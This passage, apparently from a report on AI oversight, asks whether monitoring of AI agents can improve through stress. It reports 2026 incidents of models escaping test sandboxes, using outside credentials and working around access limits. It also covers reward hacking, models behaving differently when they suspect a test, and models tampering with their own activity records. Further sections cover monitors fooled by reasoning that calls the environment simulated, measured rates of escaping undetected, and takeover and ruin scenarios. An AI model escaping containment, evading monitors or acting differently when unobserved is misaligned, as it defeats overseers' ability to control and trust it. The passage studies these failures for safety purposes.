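Anthropic attributes the decline in biased reasoning to independent changes in training, not to the incidents. It had not closely tracked biased reasoning before the investigation. If earlier failures helped, they were probably less dramatic ones. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on another model after noticing signs of reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards without doing the task properly. In April, it froze changes to its training exercises for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the exercises.

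An experiment supports the view that this work mattered. Researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 exercises that allowed cheating, then put it through a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack. This model attacked in 38% of runs, while the eight ordinary models never did. The result also shows that the simulation could detect a dangerous model. Without that evidence, the ordinary models' zero scores could have meant that the test was too easy to pass.

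### Which monitors would have caught the break-ins

Anthropic also replayed three of the incidents through its monitors, and its new classifier for sandbox escapes reliably caught them. This is a useful minimum check, but Anthropic built the classifier in response to these incidents, so the replay cannot show how it would handle a stressor that did not inform its design.

Monitors that Anthropic had built for other purposes provide a better test. One is a set of classifiers that stop customers from using Claude for hacking. Another is the auto-mode classifier, which checks the actions of Claude's programming agent before they run. A third is an offline monitor that reads transcripts afterwards and looks for sabotage and extreme recklessness.

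| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Internal research model | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking classifiers | Flagged over 40% of turns | Flagged over 40% of turns | Flagged over 40% of turns |
| Auto-mode classifier | Blocked 66% of actions | Blocked 7% of actions | Blocked 55% of actions |
| Offline monitor | Flagged about 1% of actions | Flagged the incident after the model wrote about the harm | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack |

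The classifiers in the first row react to hacking of any kind, including the hacking that a capture-the-flag exercise asks for. They raise so many alarms that Anthropic does not use them in hacking tests, where all four incidents occurred. Their result looks excellent because one flagged turn is enough to end a session, but they would have stopped the break-ins only by stopping the tests as well.

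The offline monitor's failure on Mythos 5 is the most instructive result. The monitor treated the model's actions as permitted because it read the model's chain of thought, which repeatedly described the environment as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only instructions, actions and results, it flagged about 50% of the actions instead of 1%.

Fixing the monitor by hiding the reasoning from it would probably have made it miss the harm in the internal research model's case, where it raised the alarm only because the model had noticed the harm and written about it. A team that learned from only one of the incidents could therefore have made its monitor miss the other. The team could instead run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and send a case to a reviewer if either version raised an alarm, though reviewers would then have more false alarms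 to check. The airline studies similarly found that airlines learned more from incidents with varied causes than from those with repeated ones.

### Better oversight or fewer risky operations

Anthropic and AISI responded to the incidents by pausing some of their work. Anthropic paused hacking tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, its riskier training exercises. OpenAI had also paused some model work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). AISI paused its most dangerous tests until it had tightened control of internet access, added real-time monitoring and reconsidered the tests' design. By 1 October it was able to resume most of its testing.

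Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, described milder cases. For example, Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around limits on access to data. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world effects minimal. Its response was again a restriction. It cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

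Restrictions of this kind can prevent harm immediately, but like the invented company's ban on payments, they don't make the monitors better at spotting it. The developer also loses information, because it can't learn how a model behaves on the web from a test without web access.

Some changes did extend oversight. Anthropic now monitors nearly all internal use of its agents, at least after the fact, and stops a test or training run when a model probes its sandbox. The simulated incidents are now a standard part of pre-release testing, so the lesson no longer depends on anyone remembering it. With wider coverage, people will hear about more failures even if each monitor is no more accurate than before. It is harder to tell whether the monitors are more accurate, because the best results come from replaying the incidents that the new classifier was built to catch.

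On 20 October 2026, METR published an outside review of Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

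If risk is low only because AI models have limited capability, that does not show that oversight works, and the risk may rise as more capable models arrive every few months. METR's review also shows why outside access matters. An auditor who had read only the public version would have rated the monitoring more highly than METR did, and preparing records for METR had brought the January incident to light.

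### Mythos 5.2 and the suspicion of being tested

In November 2026 Anthropic reported results for a new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in a sandbox that researchers had deliberately weakened. According to the security news site Help Net Security, the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. On its face, this is a drop of more than 90%, far larger than any in the airline or railroad studies.

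But Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion more often than other recent Claude models that it was being tested, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. In a separate test by AISI, an early version considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs. The low figure might therefore mean that the model respects boundaries, or that it does so only when it recognizes a test.

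Earlier models give some reason to worry. Upstox, an Indian broker that also publishes news, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 generally became more compliant when it suspected it was being scrutinized, though Anthropic described the effect as moderate. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) describes the same concern at OpenAI.

An average misuse rate of 3.1% does not by itself rule out very bad behaviour in the cases that matter most, when the model does not suspect a test. Suppose that Mythos 5.2 suspected a test in 96% of the weakened-sandbox scenarios and misused nothing in any of them. To reach 3.1% overall, it would have to misuse something in more than three-quarters of the other 4%. The real rate in those scenarios is almost certainly lower. AISI's 96% comes from a different test, and it includes runs in which the model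 merely considered whether it was being tested.

Suspecting a test could also have the opposite effect and make misuse more likely. In Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise, models took severely harmful actions only when they had described the situation as fake in some way. In 76% of Mythos 5's harmful runs, its reasoning treated the whole environment as simulated. In the rest, it treated the infrastructure as real but the people as bots or actors. If Mythos 5.2 reasons in the same way, the 3.1% overstates how much misuse to expect when it believes a situation is real.

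Claude Opus 5.5 misused outside credentials or files in 3.3% of scenarios, almost the same rate as Mythos 5.2. If Opus 5.5 is among the recent models that less often voiced suspicion of being tested, suspicion probably does not explain most of the improvement, because a less suspicious model did about as well. This evidence is only suggestive, since the two models differ in other ways and a model can recognize a test without mentioning it. Much of the fall from 39% is probably real, but using 3.1% to forecast behaviour outside tests would require an experiment that varies the suspicion and keeps the task the same.

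### Models that are harder to monitor

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) used 25 interviews with experts to assess how AI oversight was likely to change. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

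凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, gives figures for the hardest mathematics problems that models could solve without writing down any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from about six minutes for the best earlier model. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning relies on the model having to write down difficult plans. As models can do more without writing, a harmful plan is less likely to appear in the text.

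In another experiment, researchers instructed models to try to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The version tested was an early one without its usual safeguards. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

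The 45% and 3.1% figures are compatible because they measure different things. The weakened-sandbox test measured how often the model crossed a boundary without being told to, and AISI's test measured how well it could escape unnoticed when instructed to. On these figures, Mythos 5.2 is less inclined to cross boundaries than Mythos 5 was, and better at avoiding an alarm than the earlier models AISI tested. An oversight team might welcome the first change, but the second could still make its work harder, since the team exists for the occasions when a model's inclinations turn out to be bad.

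The developers report a similar trend. Google DeepMind acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than earlier versions, and OpenAI reported a significant decline in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's agents had also tried to tamper with records of their own activity, but their reasoning about it remained visible, and METR found no evidence that they had successfully manipulated that reasoning. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) suggests that models may be getting safer and harder to monitor at the same time. AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly when misbehaviour is difficult to hide or requires long reasoning, but has seen no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

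### Why an adapting hazard changes the argument

The ground-warning devices that followed the TWA crash of 1974 stayed useful because the terrain stayed the same. The hazards facing AI oversight systems change, because attackers try something else when a monitor stops them and developers replace the overseen model with a more capable one.

A simple model shows what this does to the repair loop. Let m be the monitor's miss rate. In each round the team's repairs cut it by a fraction g, and the other side's adaptation then raises it by a fraction h:

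new m = old m × (1 − g) × (1 + h)

If g is 20%, the result depends entirely on h. The last column of the table starts from the invented monitor's miss rate of 10%.

| Adaptation per round (h) | Net factor per round | Miss rate after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.88 | 2.8% |
| 25% | 1.00 | 10% |
| 40% | 1.12 | 31% |

In all three cases, the team finds weaknesses and repairs them equally well, and each repair succeeds. Yet the monitor ends up much better, unchanged or three times worse. An adaptation rate of 25% is needed to cancel a repair rate of 20%, because adaptation acts on the smaller miss rate left after the repair. In general, a repair rate of g is cancelled by an adaptation rate of h = g/(1 − g). The model is only a sketch, and it breaks down at high miss rates because a miss rate cannot exceed 100%.

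A team that retests only against old attacks would not see the difference, because the retest measures the repairs but not the adaptation. Its measured miss rate would fall by 20% every round, reaching about 1% after ten rounds. If h is 40%, the true miss rate at that point would be 31%.

Adaptation can also happen in jumps. AISI's figure for unnoticed escapes at least tripled between the earlier models and Mythos 5.2. The figure combines skill at escaping with skill at avoiding alarms, so it is not a pure miss rate, but it gives a rough idea of how large a jump can be. Suppose the invented team makes five successful rounds of repairs while the company's agents stay the same, and its monitor's miss rate falls from 10% to 3.3% of harmful sessions. If the company then adopts a new model that triples the miss rate, the monitor misses 9.8%, almost as many as before the repairs. The team would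 have to eliminate two-thirds of those misses to undo the increase in a single round.

The two rates are not independent either. An attacker learns something about the monitor from each blocked attack. Training a model against a monitor can also make the monitor less informative. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, wants developers to weigh this risk when they consider training on a model's reasoning. A team might raise g from 20% to 30% by using its monitor's alarms to train the agents, but if this also raises h from 25% to 50%, the net factor rises from 1.00 to 1.05, so the monitor ends up worse.

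A team can therefore do better by slowing the other side's adaptation than by speeding up repairs. With g at 20%, reducing h from 40% to 10% lowers the net factor from 1.12 to 0.88. With h still at 40%, the team would have to nearly double g, to 37%, to get the same result. Anthropic took steps of this kind in 2026. After discovering that some of its training runs had accidentally used a model's chain of thought, it added technical measures to make this less likely. It also modified the escape classifier it uses in training so that models would have less incentive to learn to evade it.

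## Failures too large to learn from

The repair loop works only if someone can fix the system after each failure. Boeing, NASA and Anthropic all survived their failures and could change their designs afterwards, but some AI failures might leave nobody able to do so.

Ruin is a loss after which a system, or the people who depend on it, cannot continue or recover. The argument against trying to gain from such losses has two premises and a conclusion:

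1. People can improve an oversight system after a failure only if they survive it, find out what happened and still have the power to change something.
2. Some failures of AI oversight could leave nobody who meets all three conditions.
3. Nobody can gain from those failures, so gain from stress cannot be the goal for them.

The first premise is close to true by definition, but it doesn't specify who has to survive. Engineers can restore the monitor's software after an attack destroys it, and if an attack bankrupts the company, other companies can still study what happened. Learning stops only when a failure removes everyone's ability to respond, which could happen without any deaths. For example, if AI agents took over the computers that developers use to correct or stop them, the developers might understand exactly what had gone wrong but be unable to act on it.

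The second premise is more controversial. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) defined an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth, or permanently and drastically limit its potential. His examples included a superintelligent machine with badly chosen goals. He argued that trial and error cannot work for such risks because people would have no chance to learn from the error, so they must foresee the danger and pay to prevent it. He added that our habits and institutions developed through repeated disasters that humanity survived, such as epidemics and wars, and may not suit existential risks.

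One of Bostrom's examples is the first atomic bomb test. Some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. We now know that this was physically impossible, but Bostrom counts it as a risk at the time because people had to act on what they knew. They could not have settled the question by exploding a bomb to see what happened.

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) criticize a book that predicts human extinction from superintelligent AI, and call such arguments unfalsifiable. This is a serious objection to anyone who says that ruin is likely. The ruin argument assumes only that ruin is probable enough to plan for. Someone who puts the chance at practically zero can reasonably ignore the argument.

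### Taleb's rule for systemic ruin

Taleb agrees with most of this argument. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014), Taleb, Read and colleagues distinguish local harm from systemic ruin. Local harm stays near its source, so people can use past data to weigh it against the benefits. Systemic ruin spreads and is irreversible. If an action might cause systemic ruin, they want whoever proposes it to show with near-certainty that it is safe before anyone goes ahead. They write that "local failure serves as information for improvement", while global failure does not. This fits Taleb's condition that an antifragile system must have a short left tail.

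The principle applies only where harm can spread through a whole system and extreme outcomes carry a lot of weight. Taleb and colleagues include genetically modified crops because the plants can spread beyond anyone's control. They exclude small-scale nuclear power because even a meltdown would do limited, local damage. Their conclusions depend mostly on these classifications, which the principle cannot settle. A reader could accept the rule about ruin and still doubt that modified maize could cause it.

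AI failures need to be sorted in the same way, into local and systemic. If one of the invented company's agents deletes a customer's database, the harm is local, although it may ruin that customer. If a thousand companies share a monitor, a weakness in it could cause systemic harm.

Taleb and colleagues, like Leveson, would rather remove a threat than add a safeguard, because a safeguard can create new systemic risks. If a thousand hospitals connected their agents to one emergency stop, the stop could halt a spreading attack, but a false alarm would halt the agents in every hospital at once. Removing the agents' access to critical equipment would avoid both problems.

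The weakest part of the paper is that it treats the harm of ruin as infinite, so that any chance of ruin outweighs any finite benefit. Inaction can carry a chance of ruin too. If advanced AI might help to stop a deadly pandemic, both building it and refusing to build it would have infinite expected harm, and the rule would give no basis for choosing between them. Taleb and colleagues reply in part that some risks are practically zero because the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations, but AI has no such record. Bostrom had already warned that precautionary rules about the burden of proof can easily become too simplistic.

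### A hundred stressors with a 1% chance of ruin

The ruin argument holds even if no harm is infinite, because small risks add up. Suppose each stressor halves the hypothetical monitor's miss rate, which starts at 10%, but also carries a 1% chance of ruining the company. The company's chance of surviving n stressors is then 0.99ⁿ.

| Stressors | Miss rate if the company survives | Chance of surviving this far |
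|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 99% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 95% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 90% |
| 50 | Practically zero | 61% |
| 100 | Practically zero | 37% |

If 1,000 companies did this, about 366 would end up with nearly perfect monitors, and the other 634 would be ruined.

Each additional stressor also brings less benefit but carries the same 1% chance of ruin. With 100 harmful sessions a week, the first stressor prevents five misses a week, while the tenth prevents about one every two years. A sensible company would therefore stop long before the hundredth.

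AI systems can accumulate such risks quickly because people use them so often. Taleb and colleagues give a one-in-ten-thousand chance of ruin as an example of a risk that looks small. If each of the company's 10,000 weekly sessions carried that risk, the chance of ruin in the first week would be 63%.

Taleb and colleagues conclude that anyone who keeps taking such risks is certain to be ruined eventually. This is true if the risk stays constant, but not if it falls fast enough. Suppose each stressor also halves the chance that the next one causes ruin, from 1% to 0.5%, then to 0.25%. These chances add up to no more than 2%, so the company has about a 98% chance of surviving any number of stressors.

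The argument therefore depends on whether the lessons that reduce ordinary misses also reduce the chance of ruin. They would if both came from the same weaknesses. But if ruin could come only from a kind of attack unlike those behind ordinary misses, the chance of ruin might stay at 1% while the miss rate fell almost to zero.

### The barbell strategy

To avoid ruin, Taleb recommends the barbell strategy, which the glossary of his book *The Black Swan* (2007) describes as protecting most assets from every source of uncertainty while putting a small portion into high-risk strategies.

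Geman, Geman and Taleb (2014), in *Tail Risk Constraints and Maximum Entropy*, give a formal version. For example, an investor who puts 80% of a portfolio into the safest assets and the rest into very risky ones cannot lose more than 20%, however badly they have misjudged the risky assets. Someone who puts everything into a medium-risk fund may also expect to lose no more than 20%, but that limit depends on a forecast. Taleb and Sandis (2013), in *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events*, warn that small errors in a model can turn a risk of one in a million into one in 50.

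A barbell strategy for the invented company would combine very cautious live operation with very aggressive testing. Its live agents would have few permissions and low spending limits, and could take only actions that somebody can reverse. Testers would try the most damaging attacks they could think of on an isolated copy. The company would avoid the middle ground of moderately risky experiments on real customers.

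The barbell works only if losses on the risky side cannot reach the safe side. An investor who borrows money to buy the risky assets can lose the safe 80% as well. A test environment with an open internet connection has the same flaw.

Oversight has to limit the worst possible loss, because even a small risky part can cause ruin. Euromoney's *Nassim Taleb's five ways to beat black swans* advises companies to keep 70% to 90% of what they do low-risk, so that the probability of ruin is close to zero. But if the invented company handled 99% of its sessions cautiously and gave the agents in the other 1% the power to delete every customer's backups, it could still lose everything.

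### Whether small failures resemble large ones

Supporters of antifragile AI do not propose learning from irrecoverable failures. Jin and Lee recommend stress tests in simulated or small-scale environments, where failures are recoverable. If a test has to be run live, they want users to consent and developers to have a fallback.

In *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) makes a similar reply to the claim that developers have only one try. He argues that they can learn from non-existential failures, for example by catching AI systems that attempt to take over. He also points out that people sometimes get complex things right the first time, as with the Moon landing, generally by practising in lower-stakes conditions that are similar enough to the real ones.

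This is a good answer to anyone who thinks people can learn nothing about a catastrophe in advance. But it depends on what counts as "similar enough". Bostrom notes that small meteor impacts help scientists estimate the probability of a much larger one. He also says most of the serious existential risks have no such precedent.

Taleb's own theory gives a reason to doubt that small failures reveal large ones. Harm to a fragile thing accelerates as the stressor grows, and Taleb and colleagues warn about pollutants that people consider safe because they have seen only the effects of small doses. By the same reasoning, a company that learns only from small stressors may never find out where harm starts to accelerate.

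Suppose the company's reviewers can handle 40 more alarms a day. Engineers simulate attacks by 5, 10 and 20 agents. Each agent sets off one alarm and does $1,000 of damage before a reviewer stops it, so the losses are $5,000, $10,000 and $20,000. At that rate, 200 agents would cause a loss of $200,000. But 160 of their 200 alarms would go unread that day. If each of those 160 agents did $50,000 of damage, the total loss would be about $8 million, or 40 times the forecast. A simulation with 50 agents would have exposed the problem, so a useful test has to push the system past its limits, in an environment where failure is harmless.

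It is harder to extrapolate from small-scale tests when the concern is a model's motives than when it is the number of attackers. A model too weak to escape human control has little to gain from trying, so its good behaviour is limited evidence about how a stronger model that could succeed would behave. Carlsmith's essay *Giving AIs safe motivations* treats this as the central challenge, because nobody can safely and directly test whether the stronger model would behave well when it had the chance to take over.

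*Irretrievability, or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, an essay on the danger of having only one try, quotes a more hopeful view from the researcher Sam Marks. He suggests that AI systems may start to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give developers some chances to improve their methods. This is plausible if skill at deception grows gradually. Developers would also have to remove the cause of the deception, because a model that had only learned to pass the test would look just as honest.

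An essay on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog favours trial and error with several independent safeguards, but warns that relying on the same tests many times creates a selection pressure that undermines them. Suppose developers retrain every model that fails an honesty test until it passes. Each round of retraining has a 70% chance of making the model honest, a 10% chance of teaching it to hide its dishonesty and a 20% chance of changing nothing. Eventually every model passes, so every repair appears to have worked, but one in eight models is still dishonest in a way the test cannot detect.

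The essay proposes using about half a dozen safeguards that no model could defeat all at once, which it describes as probably possible but not guaranteed. The developers in the example would also need an honesty test that they never use to decide which models to retrain.

### Whether the containment is real

The safety of a test depends on its containment. In 2026, AI models reached real organizations' systems from tests that developers had believed were isolated. Those organizations could recover, but the same leak with a more capable model might be much worse.

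The chance that a test causes ruin is the chance of a leak multiplied by the chance that a leak would cause ruin. If the company runs 200 tests a year, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a leak, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 18%. That risk may be acceptable if the worst result is that an agent deletes a practice account, but not if the agent could copy itself to computers that nobody can shut down.

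Developers should therefore plan for the containment to fail, and run a test only if they could recover from a leak. They can limit the damage by using fake passwords, computers with no network hardware, or a model too weak to do lasting harm. Each of these makes the test less realistic. A model might recognize a fake password, and results from a weak model may not apply to a strong one. At some point developers have to choose between a realistic test that could cause ruin and a safe test that leaves the most important question open. If they choose the safe test, they should withhold the permissions that it could not cover.

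### What a record of small successes can hide

A company that survived 100 stressors could not conclude that they were safe, just as 60 years without an accidental nuclear detonation hardly settles the risk of one. It would need to survive about 300 trials to rule out a 1% risk per trial at the usual 95% confidence level, and about three million to rule out a risk of one in a million. Even then, the result would apply only to similar stressors.

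Taleb and colleagues compare this mistake to calling Russian roulette safe because the last player survived. They also cite the 2008 financial crisis. Economic data had looked stable since the 1980s, and people called the period "the great moderation". During those years financial firms became more dependent on one another, so the small fluctuations hid a growing risk that many would fail together.

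Confidence can also lead managers to raise the stakes. Suppose the company's agents make payments of up to $50 for two years without a serious error, and managers then raise the limit to $50,000. The clean record is good evidence about small payments but much weaker evidence about large ones, which attract more skilled thieves. Managers could easily, and wrongly, assume that the record justified the higher limit.

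### Who pays for the lesson

Oversight systems can also improve through failures that harm people who gain nothing from the improvement. A company learns something when a customer loses money to an agent, but that customer may never use its service again. If an agent breaks into an outsider's computer, the outsider may not even have heard of the company.

*Antifragile* (Verraes, 2013), a blog post on Taleb's book, quotes his rule: "Thou shalt not have antifragility at the expense of the fragility of others." A company that released a weak monitor to learn from the resulting harm would break this rule, however much the monitor improved.

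Some of Taleb's examples fit his rule awkwardly. Casnocha's review of *Antifragile* quotes him describing the victims of the Titanic as a sacrifice for the greater good. He argues that without the sinking, people would have kept building larger ships until a worse disaster occurred. He says the deaths "unarguably" saved more lives than were lost, but nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. A future benefit also would not have justified sinking the ship on purpose.

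Stolyarov, in *Fragile Reasoning in Nassim Taleb’s “Antifragile”*, objects that Taleb condemns gains at others' expense but praises evolution, which works through the deaths of most organisms. Taleb could answer that explaining how evolution works is different from recommending it as a policy. This is a fair defence until somebody uses evolution as a model for a safety system, because they then have to say who takes the place of the organisms that die.

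Taleb and Sandis argue that anyone whose actions might harm others should be exposed to some of the damage, which they call having skin in the game. Otherwise people have an incentive to hide the risk of rare, large losses. Suppose a supplier earns a $100,000 bonus for each year without a serious incident. It can choose a monitor that prevents minor incidents but has a 1% chance each year of causing a $500 million loss. In most years the results would look excellent to both the supplier and its customers. But if the contract limits the supplier's liability to $1 million, the supplier would gain an average of $89,000 a year, while its customers would lose an average of about $5 million.

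Raising the supplier's liability would help, but no company can pay more than it owns, and after a global catastrophe there might be nobody left to collect. Taleb and Sandis accept that skin in the game may not be enough, and say that some people should never be allowed to make certain decisions involving systemic risks. Since people often hide failures for fear of blame, the liability should fall on the company and on the managers who decide what risks to take, not on the engineer who reports a mistake.

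Consent only partly solves the problem. A customer can agree to try an experimental payment agent in return for a discount and a promised refund. But if someone tricks the agent into sending stolen money through other people's accounts, those account holders haven't agreed to the risk.

### Seeking stressors and learning from those that arrive

A company can refuse to cause harm for the sake of a lesson and still learn all it can from harm that happens anyway. Ignoring the lesson would expose the next customer to the same danger, though learning from the harm does not make it acceptable.

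| Stressor | Should the company seek it? | What should it do if it happens? |
|---|---|---|
| A simulated attack on an isolated copy | Yes, if it could recover from a leak | Repair the weakness and test a different attack |
| A small loss to a customer who has agreed to a trial | Only if safer tests cannot answer the question | Refund the customer and investigate |
| Harm to an outsider | No | Stop it, compensate the outsider and share the lesson |
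| Systemic ruin | No | Nobody may be able to respond, so prevention has to come first |

One argument for tolerating real failures comes from forest management. Verraes describes how preventing every small wildfire lets dry wood accumulate until a much larger fire starts. If oversight worked the same way, a company that prevented every small failure would let the conditions for a disaster build up.

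The comparison leaves out that small fires are useful because they burn the fuel. When an agent steals $50, the weakness that let it do so remains until somebody repairs it, and an attacker may exploit it again the next day. A small failure can still provide information and keep people alert, but the company can often get both from drills.

How a company rewards its staff affects which stressors they seek. If managers praise the monitor's team for how much it improves after incidents, a team that prevents incidents has less improvement to show than one that lets them happen and then recovers well. Managers could instead reward the team for finding weaknesses in isolated tests and fixing them before anyone outside the company gets hurt.

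## What would show that an antifragility claim is false

Suppose the invented company attacks copies of its monitor for a year, repairs what it finds and announces that the monitor is antifragile. A customer could reasonably ask what result would have led the company to say it wasn't. If there is no such result, the customer learns nothing about the monitor from the announcement.

A claim is falsifiable if it rules out some possible observation. The philosopher Karl Popper (1957), in *Science*, argued that this is what makes a theory scientific. Einstein's theory of gravity predicted that starlight would bend near the Sun, and observations during the 1919 eclipse could have shown that it did not. Popper contrasted this with Alfred Adler's theory that feelings of inferiority drive behaviour. Adler's theory could explain both a man who drowns a child and a man who dies trying to save one, because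 each needs to prove that he dares to do it. Adler's followers saw confirmation everywhere, but no behaviour could have counted against the theory. Popper concluded that a confirmation supports a theory only if the prediction was risky.

One failed prediction need not refute a theory, because another assumption may be wrong. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives the example of Uranus, which departed from the orbit that Newton's laws predicted. Astronomers kept the laws, supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus, and calculated where it must be. They found Neptune there in 1846. Popper accepted changes like this, which lead to new predictions that could fail, but he objected to ad hoc changes, which only explain away the failure.

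### How the claim escapes refutation

A monitor's miss rate might fall during a year of attacks for reasons unrelated to the attacks, perhaps because a supplier delivered a better model. People who believe in antifragility can still credit every such improvement to stress. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) advises evaluators to ask whether a piece of evidence also supports the opposite claim. Suppose the miss rate would fall in 80% of years if attacks help, and in 70% of years if they do nothing. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that attacks help should raise that to only 53% after seeing the rate fall.

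If the miss rate rises instead, believers can say that the attacks were so strong that they overwhelmed the team, or too weak to teach it anything. Taleb's qualification that stress helps only "up to a point" is sensible, but unless someone says where that point is, no result can count against the claim. The company could rescue the claim legitimately, as in the Neptune case, by suggesting that exercises with 15 attackers produce more findings than its engineers can fix, predicting that exercises with five will lower the miss rate, and then testing that prediction.

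The third way to avoid falsification is to redraw the system's boundary around whatever survived. If the monitor fails, its defenders can say that the company learned from the failure, or, if the company goes bankrupt, that the industry did. Grassi and colleagues note that the boundary between a system and its environment depends on the observer's perspective, so no choice is wrong in itself. But the company told its customers that the monitor was antifragile, and that doesn't become true because competitors learned from its failure.

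No experiment could refute Taleb's mathematics, but one could refute a prediction of how many sessions the monitor will miss at different loads.

### What a testable claim fixes in advance

The company can block these escapes by writing down six things before the first attack.

| What to fix | The company's entry | The excuse it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| System | The monitor and the engineers who update it, but not the agents or the rest of the company | "The company as a whole learned" |
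| Stressor | Red-team attacks that try to steal data or money | "It got better at handling something else" |
| Dose range | One exercise a month with 5 to 15 attackers | "The dose was wrong" |
| Measure | The share of planted harmful sessions that the monitor misses, and the largest loss | "It improved in ways the figures don't capture" |
| Time horizon | Six months after the first exercise | "The benefit will come later" |
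| Comparison | Monitors that get the same engineering hours but no attacks | "It would have been worse without the stress" |

The dose is the hardest entry to fill in. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that software usually fails because of a particular, non-obvious combination of events rather than too much of some measurable stress. They wrote that engineers did not know how to characterize the stress of a program's environment. One clever attacker may do more damage than 15 ordinary ones, so the number of attackers measures a dose only if their skill and methods stay about the same. The idea of a dose fits human reviewers better, since 150 alarms a day are clearly more than 100.

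Developers of AI models already face similar demands when they write a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals of its own. The reviewers found that severe harm was not defined, and that it was unclear whether the system was the model alone or also its tools, memory and guardrails. They recommended adding an explanation of what observed behaviour would invalidate the argument, because it relies on models lacking some abilities that developers are actively working to give them.

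The safety case was still explicit enough for outsiders to challenge. One of its claims was that an AI system would need the stealth of a top human expert to cause severe harm under normal oversight. The reviewers cited two accidents that involved no stealth as counterexamples. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a software error sent millions of orders to the market in 45 minutes. But Knight Capital's loss does not meet the reviewers' own definition of severe harm, which was a loss above $1 billion, or many deaths or injuries.

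### Results that would defeat each version

Each meaning of antifragility makes a different prediction, so each needs its own test.

| Version of the claim | Result that would defeat it |
|---|---|
| Gain from variability | Within the stated range, uneven stress gives a worse average result than even stress with the same total |
| Gain from experience | Stressed monitors do no better than unstressed ones on held-out stressors |
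| Benefit from a small dose | Reviewers who get planted cases catch no more real cases than reviewers who get none |
| Improvement by selection | After the company retires its worst monitors, the rest do no better on a new test than the whole group did |
| Gain from options | Staff who choose between two monitors each week get no better results than they would with the main one alone |
| Growing resilience | The system takes as long as before to recover from disturbances of the same kind and size |
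| Falling average regret | The average rises, or it falls while the latest results get worse |
| Any of these as a safety claim | The left tail grows |

The last row applies even if the average loss falls. Suppose the monitor used to miss ten sessions a week that cost customers $1,000 each, or $520,000 a year. After a year of attacks and repairs it misses only five a week, but the repairs have created a gap that allows one $200,000 theft a year. The yearly loss falls to $460,000, but the worst single loss is now 200 times as large. The company has gained from experience on average, but a customer who cannot survive a $200,000 loss is less safe.

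Gain from variability is easier to test than gain from experience because nobody has to wait for the system to learn. The company could randomly choose which months have a steady 10,000 sessions a week and which alternate between 5,000 and 15,000. It would freeze the monitor throughout, so that learning doesn't affect the results. If the monitor misses more in the uneven months, the claim fails for that range of loads.

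### What a falling failure rate shows

For decades, engineers have measured how much systems improve through testing. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015) describes the US defence department's traditional process, "test, analyze, and fix". Testers run a system until it fails, engineers find the cause and change the design, and testers check that the change worked and added no new fault. A reliability growth model estimates how fast the system improves over many cycles.

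The most common model grew out of a pattern that an engineer named Duane reported in 1964 in tests of aircraft equipment. The number of failures by time t is

N(t) = a·t^b

where a sets the scale and b shows the trend. As NIST's *NHPP power law* explains, the failure rate at time t is then a·b·t^(b−1). If b is below 1, failures become rarer as testing goes on. If b is 1, the rate is constant, and if b is above 1, failures become more frequent.

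Suppose the company runs a steady stream of attacks against an isolated copy of its monitor and repairs each weakness it finds. The copy has missed 20 attacks by hour 1,000 and 30 by hour 2,000. Doubling the time multiplied the misses by 1.5, so b is ln 1.5 / ln 2, or about 0.58, and the monitor is improving. If the copy had missed 45 by hour 2,000, b would be ln 2.25 / ln 2, or about 1.17, and the monitor would be getting worse.

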